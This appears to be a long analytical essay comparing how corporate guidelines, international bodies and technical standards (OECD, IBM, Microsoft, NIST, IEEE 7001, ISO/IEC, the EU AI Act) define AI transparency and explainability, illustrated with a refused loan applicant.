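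Microsoft has meanwhile published its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), the framework its own teams follow when building AI systems. Microsoft also issues regular transparency reports, most recently for 2026, and Transparency Notes on individual products. The notes are for customers, many of whom are building their own products. If the scoring company used a Microsoft model, it could learn from a note what the model does badly, but an applicant would learn nothing from the note about their refusal.

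IBM has added explainability to its promises. In *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* (2017), IBM promised to make clear when and why it was applying AI, where the main data came from and how it trained its systems. It did not promise to explain individual outputs. A later version, from Ginni Rometty's time as chief executive, added that if AI is to help make important decisions, "it must be explainable". IBM also said it supports policies that ensure people understand how a system reached a conclusion. Both statements remain in the current text.

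IBM also publishes a set of "pillars" that treats explainability and transparency separately. Transparency is mainly for users, who must be able to see how a service works and judge its strengths and limitations. Under explainability, IBM says that any system on the market that makes recommendations with potentially significant implications for individuals should be able to explain "how and why it arrived at a particular conclusion". This is stricter than the OECD's clause iii, because it makes no allowance for what is feasible. Taken literally, it would stop the scoring company from selling a model that it could not explain. IBM is less strict about supporting documents such as error analyses, which a system's owners should make available "as appropriate".

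Since 2017, IBM's transparency commitments have also included a promise to make clear that clients own their business models and intellectual property, and to help protect their data and insights. If the scoring company were an IBM client, IBM would tell it how the tools work and would presumably let it decide what to tell the bank and the applicant.

### Why withhold anything?

Publishing everything can leave people no better informed. Microsoft argued in 2018 that publishing algorithms "will rarely provide meaningful transparency", because a deep neural network usually produces nothing that would help people understand the subtle patterns it has found. Microsoft instead recommended that designers describe the key elements of a system as clearly and completely as possible, and explore whether they could replace a model that is hard to explain with one that is easier to explain.

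A standard of usefulness can therefore require more than a standard of openness. If the scoring company posted all its code online and told applicants nothing else, it would fail Principle 1.3, because hardly any applicant could use the code to understand or challenge a refusal.

A separate argument for proportionality is that uniform duties would fall mostly on harmless uses. *What is AI transparency?*, an IBM explainer by Jonker, Gomstyn and McGrath, contrasts mortgage evaluations with the software that sorts sounds for a virtual assistant. A law that required an explanation of every output would also cover spam filters and spelling suggestions. People would probably stop reading the explanations, including the one about their mortgage, because they would receive so many.

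Explanation systems would also cost money, and a lender with a few hundred customers cannot spread that cost over millions of loans as a large bank can. If small lenders stopped lending, applicants would have fewer other lenders to try after a refusal. Companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but they are not alone in wanting proportionality, since Vredenburgh's moral right to an explanation also excludes low-stakes decisions.

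The argument about code applies only to laypeople. A company that also wants to withhold its code from a consumer group's experts has to justify this on grounds of trade secrecy or security.

### Who decides what is useful

Limiting disclosure to "useful" information is a problem because the organisation holding the information usually decides what is useful. Jonker and colleagues write that "organizations need to determine what information to share". The applicant can hardly challenge that decision, because they cannot ask for a fact they do not know exists.

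Suppose the scoring model gives some weight to postcodes. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft (2020) noted that a system might unintentionally use a zip code as a stand-in for race, which the law excludes from some lending decisions. The scoring company might list debts and income as the main factors and omit the postcode because it usually counted for little. The applicant would receive a clear and accurate letter but would never suspect that they had grounds for a discrimination complaint.

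The company's incentives make this more likely. The OECD's commentary mentions efforts to "increase acceptance and trust" as one aspect of transparency, and the facts that reassure people are often not the ones that would help them complain. A company can similarly abuse the word "feasible" by choosing a model too complex to explain and then relying on clause iii to excuse the lack of an explanation, even if a simpler model would have worked nearly as well.

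Information is useful for some purpose, and outsiders can check whether it serves that purpose. Clause iv already names one purpose, challenging an output. Microsoft advised NIST to start by asking who needs to understand a system, what they want to know and why. It also wanted NIST to be clearer about whether "user" means the person making a decision with AI or the person the decision affects. Once those questions are answered, a company's opinion of its own explanation letter matters much less. A regulator could, for example, plant an error in some fictional credit files, send volunteers the company's standard letter and count how many find the error.

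Governments can also decide what must be disclosed, rather than leaving that decision to whoever holds the information. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* explains that the OECD's principles are non-binding so that countries can adapt them. Some countries have written specific duties into law. According to the OECD's 2024 review, Norway requires public bodies to explain their decisions about individuals, partly so that people can appeal. Spain requires transparency about AI systems that influence working conditions. The United Kingdom has a recording standard with detailed guidelines on what public bodies should disclose when they use algorithmic tools.

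Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* calls the national rules a "patchwork" and distinguishes duties to disclose information from rights to request it. A duty to disclose requires the bank to send the applicant whatever the law lists, while a right to request lets the applicant ask whether the postcode counted. Most applicants would not think to ask, so a list drawn up by a regulator who already knows about postcodes would protect more people.

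This reply works only where someone other than the company sets the standard and checks the result. It does little to defend the companies' own principles. Google deleted "relevant explanations, and appeal" without needing anyone's permission, and IBM still decides for itself what "as appropriate" means.

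## Transparency as a documented and testable property of a system

A promise to disclose information "as appropriate" is too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken it. People who write technical standards have an old answer to this problem. They treat transparency like fire resistance, as a property that a product has to some degree, and try to word each requirement so that two inspectors examining the same product would reach the same verdict. On this view, a principle is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it.

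In *Signs for Ethical AI*, Garcia-Gasulla, Cortés and colleagues (2020) complained that none of the existing guidelines proposed specific ways to put its principles into practice, and that researchers had no established metrics for a system's transparency. Standards bodies that have worked on the problem include NIST in the United States; the IEEE, an international association of engineers; and ISO and the IEC, which jointly publish international standards for information technology. Their texts are voluntary and do not all use terms such as "transparency" in the same way.

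### NIST: what happened, how, and why

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. This information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. The chapter defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which the system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's intended purpose.

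NIST distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in the system, from explainability, which can show how the system made a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

In the loan example, a record of what happened might show that the March version of the scoring model received the applicant's file and returned a score of 540. An account of how would explain that the model compares income, debts and payment history with patterns in earlier borrowers' records, then converts the estimated risk of default into a score. An account of why would show the bank that a missed payment lowered this score, and that about one in eight borrowers with a score of 540 fail to repay.

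A bank can have one of these without the others. It might keep a perfect log of scores that nobody there understands, or a loan officer might know exactly what a score of 540 means without knowing how the model works.

The distinction between how and why is less clear than the three questions suggest. NIST's remedy for poor interpretability is to describe why a system made a particular prediction, which many other documents would call an explanation. NIST had also divided the terms differently in a draft fifteen months earlier (NIST, 2021). In that draft, transparency concerned whether the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability whether people could easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability whether the output could support a meaningful decision.

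NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provides terms for discussing transparency but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so each organisation has to devise its own test. NIST also says that measures to increase transparency should take account of the resources they require and the need to protect proprietary information.

The text is also about to change. According to NIST's page on the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these appear in the definitions above. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

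### When a system should decline to answer

NIST had earlier tried to say what makes an explanation good. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposed principles for any system intended or required to be explainable.

The Explanation principle only requires a system to supply some evidence or reasons for its output or its process. These can be wrong or unreadable and still satisfy the principle. The Meaningful principle requires that the intended recipient understand them. Explanation Accuracy requires that they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works. This is separate from whether the decision was right. For example, a scoring model may correctly predict that someone will default, while the letter explaining the decision cites a low income that had no effect on the score.

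The last principle, Knowledge Limits, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of software that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the software should reply that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, the software should say so instead of guessing.

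In lending, a case the system cannot reliably judge might be an applicant who has just arrived from abroad and has no local credit history. A model can still compute a score from a nearly empty file, and the bank may take a low score as evidence of bad financial habits. Under the Knowledge Limits principle, the system should report that it has too little data to score this person.

This can count as part of explainability, even though it restricts what a system does as well as what it reveals, because, as Phillips and colleagues point out, the reply about the apple is both an answer and an explanation. It is also fairly easy to test. An inspector can feed the software a thousand pictures of fruit and count how often it names a bird. The test matters because an internal confidence threshold may not be enough, as neural networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their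 training data. By contrast, Phillips and colleagues described measuring meaningfulness and explanation accuracy as work in progress.

### IEEE 7001: a separate grade for each audience

The IEEE went further than NIST and wrote requirements that a system can pass or fail. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, which their working group believed was the first attempt at a transparency standard. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. The IEEE treats explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, whereas NIST treats it as a distinct property.

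The draft has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor only has to check whether the system has the feature required at a given level. The two scales below are shortened and cover only robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
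|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
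| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Suppose a robot that carries meals around a care home swerves and knocks over a resident. If the robot meets level 2 for accident investigators, its log shows that a sensor detected something 40 centimetres ahead, that nobody had given a command, and that the wheels then turned right. The investigators can rule out a failed sensor and a careless command from a nurse, but they still don't know why the robot turned towards the resident.

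At level 4, the log also shows that the robot decided to go around an obstacle, and why it chose that side. The robot had classified a coat on the floor as a person and the resident, who was sitting very still, as a chair. The manufacturer knows what to fix, and the care home knows to keep the robot away from people who don't move much.

Level 4 is much harder to build. Winfield and colleagues note that the logger needs access to processes inside the robot's control system that are not normally open to other software. It also needs a control system that works in steps with reasons to record. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into wheel movements, there may be no reasons to log. The working group left open whether a system counts as transparent when people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges.

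The scales are independent, so a system's grade for investigators does not determine its grade for users. Winfield and colleagues grade an imaginary robot teddy bear at level 2 for accident investigators, because it has a data logger, and at level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. They also describe an imaginary company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company aims for level 3 for investigators and records that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording the reason gives critics something specific to dispute, which the phrase "as appropriate" does not.

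IEEE published the final version in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard keeps five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

The draft covers software as well as robots, and Winfield and colleagues mention loan recommendation systems. But the rejected applicant does not fit neatly into any of the five groups. The scoring system's users are bank staff, so the applicant is probably closest to a bystander. The scale for bystanders starts with a system identifying itself and moves on to information about the data it collects, while answers to "why did you just do that?" are for users. On that reading, a scoring system could be rated 4 for its users while the applicant learned only that it exists and what data it holds.

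### The ISO definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard that sets out ISO and the IEC's basic AI vocabulary, defines transparency as the property of a system that appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders. It defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors that influence a system's results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", without arguing that the result was the best one. NIST assigns that question to interpretability. A supplier that promises a bank "explainability" could therefore mean a description of the mechanism or the factors behind each score, depending on whether it uses NIST's vocabulary or ISO/IEC's.

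"Appropriate" and "relevant" are no easier to test than the OECD's "meaningful". ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) makes the definition more concrete by listing what can be disclosed. It sorts the items into four levels: the system's context, the system itself, the model inside it, and the datasets.

For the credit score, information about context could include the working conditions of the people who prepared the data, or the environmental impact of running the system. At the system level, the scoring company would state the product's intended purposes, its limitations and the uses the company rules out, such as screening job applicants. For the model, it would give the type of technology and the features the model extracts from an application. For the dataset, it would describe where the records came from and what biases they have.

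The taxonomy is meant to help organisations identify what their stakeholders need to know, so a company can use it without disclosing every item. It is useful mainly because it makes omissions visible. A bank that checks the scoring company's disclosures against the list will notice that they leave out excluded uses, a gap it might have missed when reading a marketing brochure.

A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes methods for achieving the explainability that different stakeholders want. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for an international standard.

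The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 12792 as a European standard in November 2025, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2025). Following the standard shows that a company complies with the AI Act only if the European Commission also lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Members of the public have to pay ISO/IEC 181 Swiss francs to read the standard's full taxonomy.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

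Developers were already documenting some of this before ISO produced its list. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", an idea taken from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. A datasheet explains a dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and cleaned, and who maintains it. The scoring company's datasheet might show that hardly any of its earlier borrowers were under 25, which would be a good reason to distrust its scores for younger applicants.

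Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards in 2019. A model card states what a model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. One of their sample cards describes software that detects smiles in photographs. The software's "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, which a single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden.

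System cards cover a whole product, including the filters and other software around a model. Meta published one in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks posts. AI companies now use the name for the long reports on testing and safety that accompany their major models. These reports can describe a model's behaviour in detail but include almost nothing about how the company made it. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes tests by outside experts at length, but in the technical report published with it, OpenAI withheld the model's size and how it constructed the training data, citing competition and safety.

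Most of these documents are for people who work with AI. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues proposed a three-layer display for everyone else, inspired by traffic signs. Simple visual signs would always be visible, a factsheet would give limited details, and anyone who wanted more could open the full information. For example, a borrower might look only at the signs, while a consumer group might read the full information.

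### Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 makes some of this documentation a legal requirement for high-risk systems in the EU. The provider must design the system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups. They must describe the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect and interpret the system's logs. The scoring company would have to tell the bank much of what a good model card contains.

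Article 13 is about as detailed as the engineers' definitions, but its central requirement is that the people using a system can interpret its output. If the bank's staff reasonably take a score of 540 to mean that an applicant is dishonest, when it only reflects a short credit history, the scoring company may have fallen short even though it filled in every heading. Whether staff can understand the score matters more than whether the documentation is complete, though it is harder to check.

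The article does not ban opaque models. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". The article also gives the applicant no rights, though it may help them indirectly, because a bank that cannot interpret a score is unlikely to be able to explain it to them.

The 2026 amendment postponed Article 13 and other rules. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. A scoring model already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

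### Control and supervision in China

China's official guidelines also treat transparency as a property of the system, but one meant to help keep the system under control. In June 2019, a government-appointed expert committee published eight governance principles for AI. The committee placed transparency under the principle "safe and controllable" rather than making it a separate principle. It asks developers to keep improving the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of their systems, which should gradually become auditable, traceable and easy to supervise.

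The committee's 2021 ethical norms contain a similar list and add that systems should become verifiable and predictable. Supervising a system requires logs and test results, which are roughly what the IEEE's scales provide for certifiers and investigators. The passage on transparency does not mention applicants who want to contest a refusal.

The Chinese principles use engineering terms but include no tests for whether a system meets them. They say "gradually" without setting a deadline, and the committee did not specify how traceable a system must be. Binding rules later made supervision more concrete. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file information about those algorithms with the internet regulator, which publishes only part of it.

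### Are measurable definitions worth having?

The best argument for measurable definitions is that some information exists only if designers plan for it. Investigators cannot recover a log that the care-home robot never kept. Airliners already have flight recorders aboard when they crash because regulators require them, and Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent essential for autonomous systems. Engineers have to install recording equipment to meet a requirement such as "level 3 for accident investigators", but they could promise to be open about accidents without installing any.

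Buyers can also write measurable requirements into a contract. A buyer would struggle to prove that a supplier had been insufficiently transparent, but it can refuse a product that doesn't log its decisions as the contract requires. A scale lets companies report poor results, and even a published score of zero gives customers accurate, specific information. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessment is especially valuable for systems that learn, because it can expose gaps in their transparency.

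Critics often object that checklists reward paperwork. The IEEE draft is open to this objection because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with a user manual and no other transparency measure would qualify. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the result for every group, though companies might prefer to advertise compliance alone.

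Developers also tend to write most about what is easiest to document. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The lack of explainability information reported in *Model Cards Revisited* fits this pattern. Including a limitations section in a template doesn't ensure that developers look for weaknesses in their models.

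Corrêa and Mönig (2024) write in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* that ethical questions rarely have easy yes-or-no answers, and that the right answer can change with the context. They still propose minimum requirements, including reports on a system's capabilities, limitations and potential biases, and they want developers to apply these requirements more rigorously where the risk is higher. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a missing report is a clear failure even if a complete one does not prove that the system is acceptable.

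The paperwork objection is strongest against tests that only check whether a document exists, and much weaker where someone can verify the contents. If a model card gives error rates by age group, a regulator with its own data can rerun the model and catch a false figure, but it can't check a paragraph about the company's commitment to fairness this way.

NIST's Meaningful principle and Article 13 both depend on the reader understanding the information, which is harder to check. An inspector can confirm in five minutes that the bank received its instructions, but it takes a small study to find out whether twenty loan officers would interpret a score of 540 correctly and in the same way.

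## Do the guidelines share one concept of transparency?

UNESCO and the EU expert group define transparency as something owed to people, the OECD defines it as useful information, and the standards bodies define it as a property that an inspector can check. Researchers who count principles across guidelines regularly find that nearly all the guidelines endorse transparency. This finding can be consistent with the differing definitions, because the researchers count whether a document mentions transparency, which shows little about what disclosure it calls for.

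### What the best-known count measured

Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 documents. One researcher tagged relevant passages with 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into eleven principles. A document counted as mentioning transparency if it had any one of the eight kinds of label they grouped under that principle: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing".

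Pooling codes like this can make documents appear to agree when they don't. Suppose that, in their guidelines, a retailer promises to label its chatbot as a machine, a campaign group demands a city's source code, and a hospital wants its doctors to understand its software's warnings. The three documents have no demand in common, but a researcher using the pooled category would count all of them as including transparency. The retailer could keep its code secret, and the hospital could leave its patients uninformed, without breaking their own guidelines.

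A total of 73 documents across eight codes guarantees only that at least one code appears in ten or more documents. The real overlap is surely much larger, since many documents use several of these terms, but the total doesn't show how large it is.

The transparency category also excludes calls for people to be able to contest a refusal, because Jobin's team filed "challenge" and "redress" under justice. UNESCO, however, includes such a call in its passage on transparency.

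It makes sense to pool related terms, because ISO/IEC's "explainability" is close to what NIST calls "interpretability", and a researcher who counted the two words separately would report a disagreement that is mostly about vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues were also open about the variety inside their category. They cite seven documents that call for developers or deployers to disclose a system's limitations, four that mention data use, three that mention source code, and two that mention investments in AI. No item has more than seven citations, though the citations may not be exhaustive.

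The documents also differed on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while most proposals for technical solutions came from the private sector. For example, the British, French and Norwegian data protection authorities wanted audits, and the companies Sage and Telefónica proposed technical measures. This split follows the issuers' interests fairly closely, because an audit lets an outsider examine the system, whereas a company can usually apply a technical fix without giving outsiders access. However, the split rests on few documents. Jobin's team cites ten for audits and six for technical solutions, and a report commissioned by the French prime minister is in both groups.

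The sample has other limits. The team read documents in only five European languages, could not search a standard database because none covers guidelines, and stopped collecting them in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles. The 84 documents also represent fewer than 84 independent opinions, because they include two editions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and three reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research group.

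### Later and larger counts

Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer who led a similar project at Harvard, had the same doubt about shared words before starting. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls skimming new sets of principles and recognising the vocabulary, "but how similar was it really?" The resulting study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents and found a theme combining transparency and explainability in 94 per cent of them. Because the study grouped the two together, this figure doesn't show how similar the documents' concepts of transparency were.

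Corrêa and colleagues identified at least 17 principles in the 200 guidelines they studied, compared with Jobin's eleven. The two teams used different samples and also differed in how finely they sorted their material. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, transparency was a value in most of the 200 guidelines and intellectual property in very few. More of them may still protect trade secrets. The OECD, for instance, doesn't make intellectual property a principle but mentions it in its commentary as a limit on transparency. A researcher who counts principles could therefore record a guideline's commitment to transparency but miss its exception for intellectual property.

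In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues used software to compare the full texts of 436 English-language documents cited in earlier comparisons. They grouped short passages by the words that occurred together. Apart from a generic group, the texts fell into three broad vocabularies: technical, regulatory and business. The groups did not change when the team repeated the analysis on only the 257 documents that matched Jobin's keywords for transparency. Gornet and colleagues conclude that engineers, regulators and business strategists now use "transparency" indiscriminately.

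This kind of software can show that a word is widespread, but not whether two authors mean the same thing by it. Gornet and colleagues also point out that keywords such as "disclosure" and "showing" are very generic. A keyword search counts every use of "showing", including those a human reader could recognise as irrelevant.

Documents on "explainable AI", by contrast, used highly technical vocabulary and almost no regulatory terms, which Gornet and colleagues interpret as a strong boundary between technical and regulatory writing. Their search partly produced this result, because two of the three keywords were LIME and SHAP, the names of software methods for explaining a model's outputs. Ordinary words such as "explain" and "explainability" appear in 67 per cent of all the documents, so lawyers and engineers both write about explanation, though mostly engineers write about the tools.

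### Checking the texts point by point

A more direct way to test for a shared concept is to break transparency into parts and check each document for each part. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) does this for seven documents, using 24 criteria. The researchers asked, for example, whether a document connects transparency with training data, whether it says users should know that they are dealing with AI, and whether it names auditors as an audience. At least two members of the team read each document and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear". They took disagreements to a larger group of at least five.

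The seven documents were the EU expert group's guidelines, the AI Act, the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard, two German guides to trustworthy AI, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, and IEEE 7000. The last two are easy to confuse with better-known texts. The OECD framework is separate from the OECD's principles, and IEEE 7000 covers ethical design in general, while IEEE 7001 defines grades of transparency.

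No two documents had a fully compatible conception of transparency. That sounds worse than it is, because the test is very demanding. Even if two documents had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each criterion, and the criteria were independent, they would agree on all 24 only about 8 per cent of the time. The individual answers are more informative:

| Question | Result across the seven documents |
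|---|---|
| Does transparency cover code, models and training data? | Consistently addressed |
| Does it include explaining particular outputs? | All but IEEE 7000 |
| Must users learn that the system uses AI? | All but ISO/IEC (absent) and IEEE 7000 (unclear) |
| Are affected people who don't use the system an audience? | All but ISO/IEC |
| Are testing or auditing organisations an audience? | Explicitly in four |
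| Are regulators an audience in their own right? | Only in the AI Act and one German guide |

This comparison supports a modest claim of convergence. Under most of these documents, developers should document the data and the model, someone should be able to explain outputs, and users should know that they are dealing with AI. But the documents are not independent, since the Act drew on the expert group's work. Genovesi and colleagues also chose them from discussions about German standards, in what they call a pilot study, so the result is not evidence about guidelines from Asia or from campaign groups.

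The guidelines do not share one concept of transparency. They differ on who should receive information, and three of them do not clearly define transparency. Genovesi and colleagues found that readers mostly have to infer the concept from the measures the documents propose. Even after discussion, the team's seven specialists rated many items "unclear", so a company can hardly be sure whether a text requires them.

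*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) avoids the pooling problem. It puts transparency and explainability under one heading but scores them separately, along with a third item on whether non-experts can understand a system. A country with detailed rules on documentation but none on explanation would get a high mark for transparency and the lowest mark for explainability, whereas Jobin's coding would have counted it simply as a yes.

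### Is explainability part of transparency?

Guidelines usually treat explainability as part of transparency. In *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022) examined the guidelines of 16 organisations, including software firms, a bank and a tax authority. Fourteen covered transparency, and 13 of those included explainability in it. Two researchers coded the texts separately and then resolved their disagreements. Most of the organisations were Finnish, and the team looked for them after a national campaign had invited Finnish enterprises to write guidelines, so some of them may have followed the same models.

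Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, also place explainability within transparency. In their scheme, transparency contributes to traceability, then to auditability and finally to accountability, whereas the EU expert group puts traceability inside transparency. Beaudouin and colleagues say that an organisation can be transparent by releasing information as it is, while an explanation usually turns raw information into something people can understand. That distinction is useful but fits awkwardly with their scheme, because if releasing a raw file already counts as transparency, explanation looks like a further step rather than a part of it.

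Others, like NIST, treat transparency and explainability as separate and equal. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), transparency is openness about how people design, train, validate and deploy a system. Explainability "complements" it by giving people outputs and reasons they can understand and act on. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Waltl and Vogl that reverses the usual order by making transparency a subcategory of explainability.

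*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* makes an odder proposal, in which explainability is a component of transparency but requires only that experts understand the reasons for a system's decisions, whereas a transparent system must make sense to people without a technical background. A scoring model that only a credit analyst could follow would be explainable but not transparent.

Beaudouin and colleagues consider these differences unimportant, except as evidence that nobody agrees on what the terms mean. That is right for most readers, but whether one term includes the other can matter to anyone who signs a contract. Suppose a bank orders a "transparent" scoring system and receives complete documentation for a neural network whose outputs nobody can explain. Under the expert group's definition, which makes explainability part of transparency, the delivery is incomplete. If the two are separate,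 the supplier has delivered what it promised and the bank should have asked for both. Under Waltl and Vogl's definition, the bank could have ordered an "explainable" system and expected transparency to be included. The bank can avoid the question by listing the documents and explanations it wants.

Almost all the organisations behind the Finnish guidelines treated explainability as part of transparency, but they differed on what to explain. Five wanted to explain the data, four the inputs and outputs, and only two the system's limitations. Only two mentioned who or what would do the explaining. One wanted AI that explains itself, and the other wanted separate tools to explain it.

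### What to reveal, to whom and why

People who ask for transparency often mean different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research literature and lists seven definitions. For a scientist, transparency can mean publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance. For someone concerned with privacy, it means saying in plain terms how a company collects and stores personal data. Someone working on fairness wants to know how the system treats different groups. Mei and colleagues conclude that people "talk past each other". For example, a loan applicant who asked why they were refused could receive a clear statement of how long the bank keeps their data, which is transparency in the privacy sense but doesn't explain the refusal.

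Transparency guidelines most easily leave out business interests. Genovesi and colleagues give the example of a company that offers a health-advice app but really wants to build a prediction model for insurers. The company could accurately describe the app's algorithm, error rates and privacy protections, and users still wouldn't know why it was offering them advice. Many of the seven documents do not require a company to disclose that reason, although the EU expert group asks for transparency about business models.

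The intended audience varies as much as what is to be made transparent. Seven of the organisations that Balasubramaniam and colleagues studied promised explanations to customers and four to users, while one mentioned developers. "Customer" is ambiguous in the loan example. The applicant is the bank's customer, but the bank is the scoring company's customer, so the scoring company could explain everything to its customers without telling the applicant anything. Only one organisation said it would describe a system's purpose to people the system might affect indirectly.

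National guidelines seem to have a similar gap, based on *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024). The review covers one text for each of ten countries that lead in AI and sorts the passages on transparency and explainability into two themes, AI developers and AI users. It defines users as non-developers who interact with AI systems, so a loan applicant who never interacts with one has no obvious place in either theme.

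This is weak evidence about the countries. Hooper and Lunn used the first suitable Google result for each country, and the passages came to about 1,800 words, a third of them from one document. One of the ten texts also appears to come from a German public broadcaster's website and to describe the broadcaster's own guidelines. The two themes may therefore reflect the method as much as the texts.

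Most guidelines are also written for systems with a single manufacturer. Of the documents in Genovesi's comparison, only the AI Act explicitly covers the case where one company builds a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks) and another turns it into a product. If the scoring company had built its product on someone else's model, the other six documents would give it little help in finding out what that model does badly. Most of the six predate the widespread use of such models.

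The disagreement over purpose is the hardest to see, because organisations can write the same sentence for different reasons. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mainly presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some mentioned legal reasons or trust, and a few mentioned democracy. Among the Finnish organisations, trust was the most common reason. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, starts from the people subject to a decision, who need explanations so that they can contest it.

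Transparency meant to build trust should be measured differently from transparency meant to help people contest decisions. A bank that wants trust might test two versions of its refusal letter and keep the one that leads to fewer complaints. If the aim is to let people contest mistakes, fewer complaints could be a bad result, because the letter might have led applicants to accept wrong scores. Jobin and colleagues note that a minority of guidelines warn that trust in AI may reduce scrutiny of the companies that make it.

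Transparency may owe its popularity to this flexibility. Jobin and colleagues cite an argument by the philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi that transparency is a "proethical" condition, which can help or hinder ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in itself. A company that wants loyal customers and a campaign group that wants to expose the company can both endorse transparency without agreeing on what the company should publish.

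Mei and colleagues propose, as a common goal, that information should be understandable to its recipient, relevant to what the recipient has experienced, and honest. Requiring honesty would rule out a letter designed only to reassure. They also doubt that a list of influential factors is honest towards laypeople if those factors did not cause the result. But they describe the goal as "user-centered", so the applicant would have to be added explicitly.

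### The refused loan under three definitions

The table below applies the three definitions to the refused loan. Each column combines several texts, so it simplifies them.

| Who is told | Owed to affected people (UNESCO, EU expert group) | Useful information (OECD) | Testable property (NIST, ISO/IEC, IEEE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | That a score was used, the reasons for the refusal, and who can review it | That a score was used, the main factors where feasible and useful, and enough to challenge the score | Perhaps only that the system exists and what data it holds; bank staff learn what the score means |
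| Regulator | Records of the data, the model and its decisions; possibly code or datasets if human rights are under serious threat | Nothing specific to regulators; the OECD puts record-keeping under accountability | Logs, test results and documentation that an inspector can check |
| Public | Why the bank uses scores and how much they influence its decisions | What the scoring system can and cannot do, normally without code or datasets | Whatever documentation the companies choose to publish |

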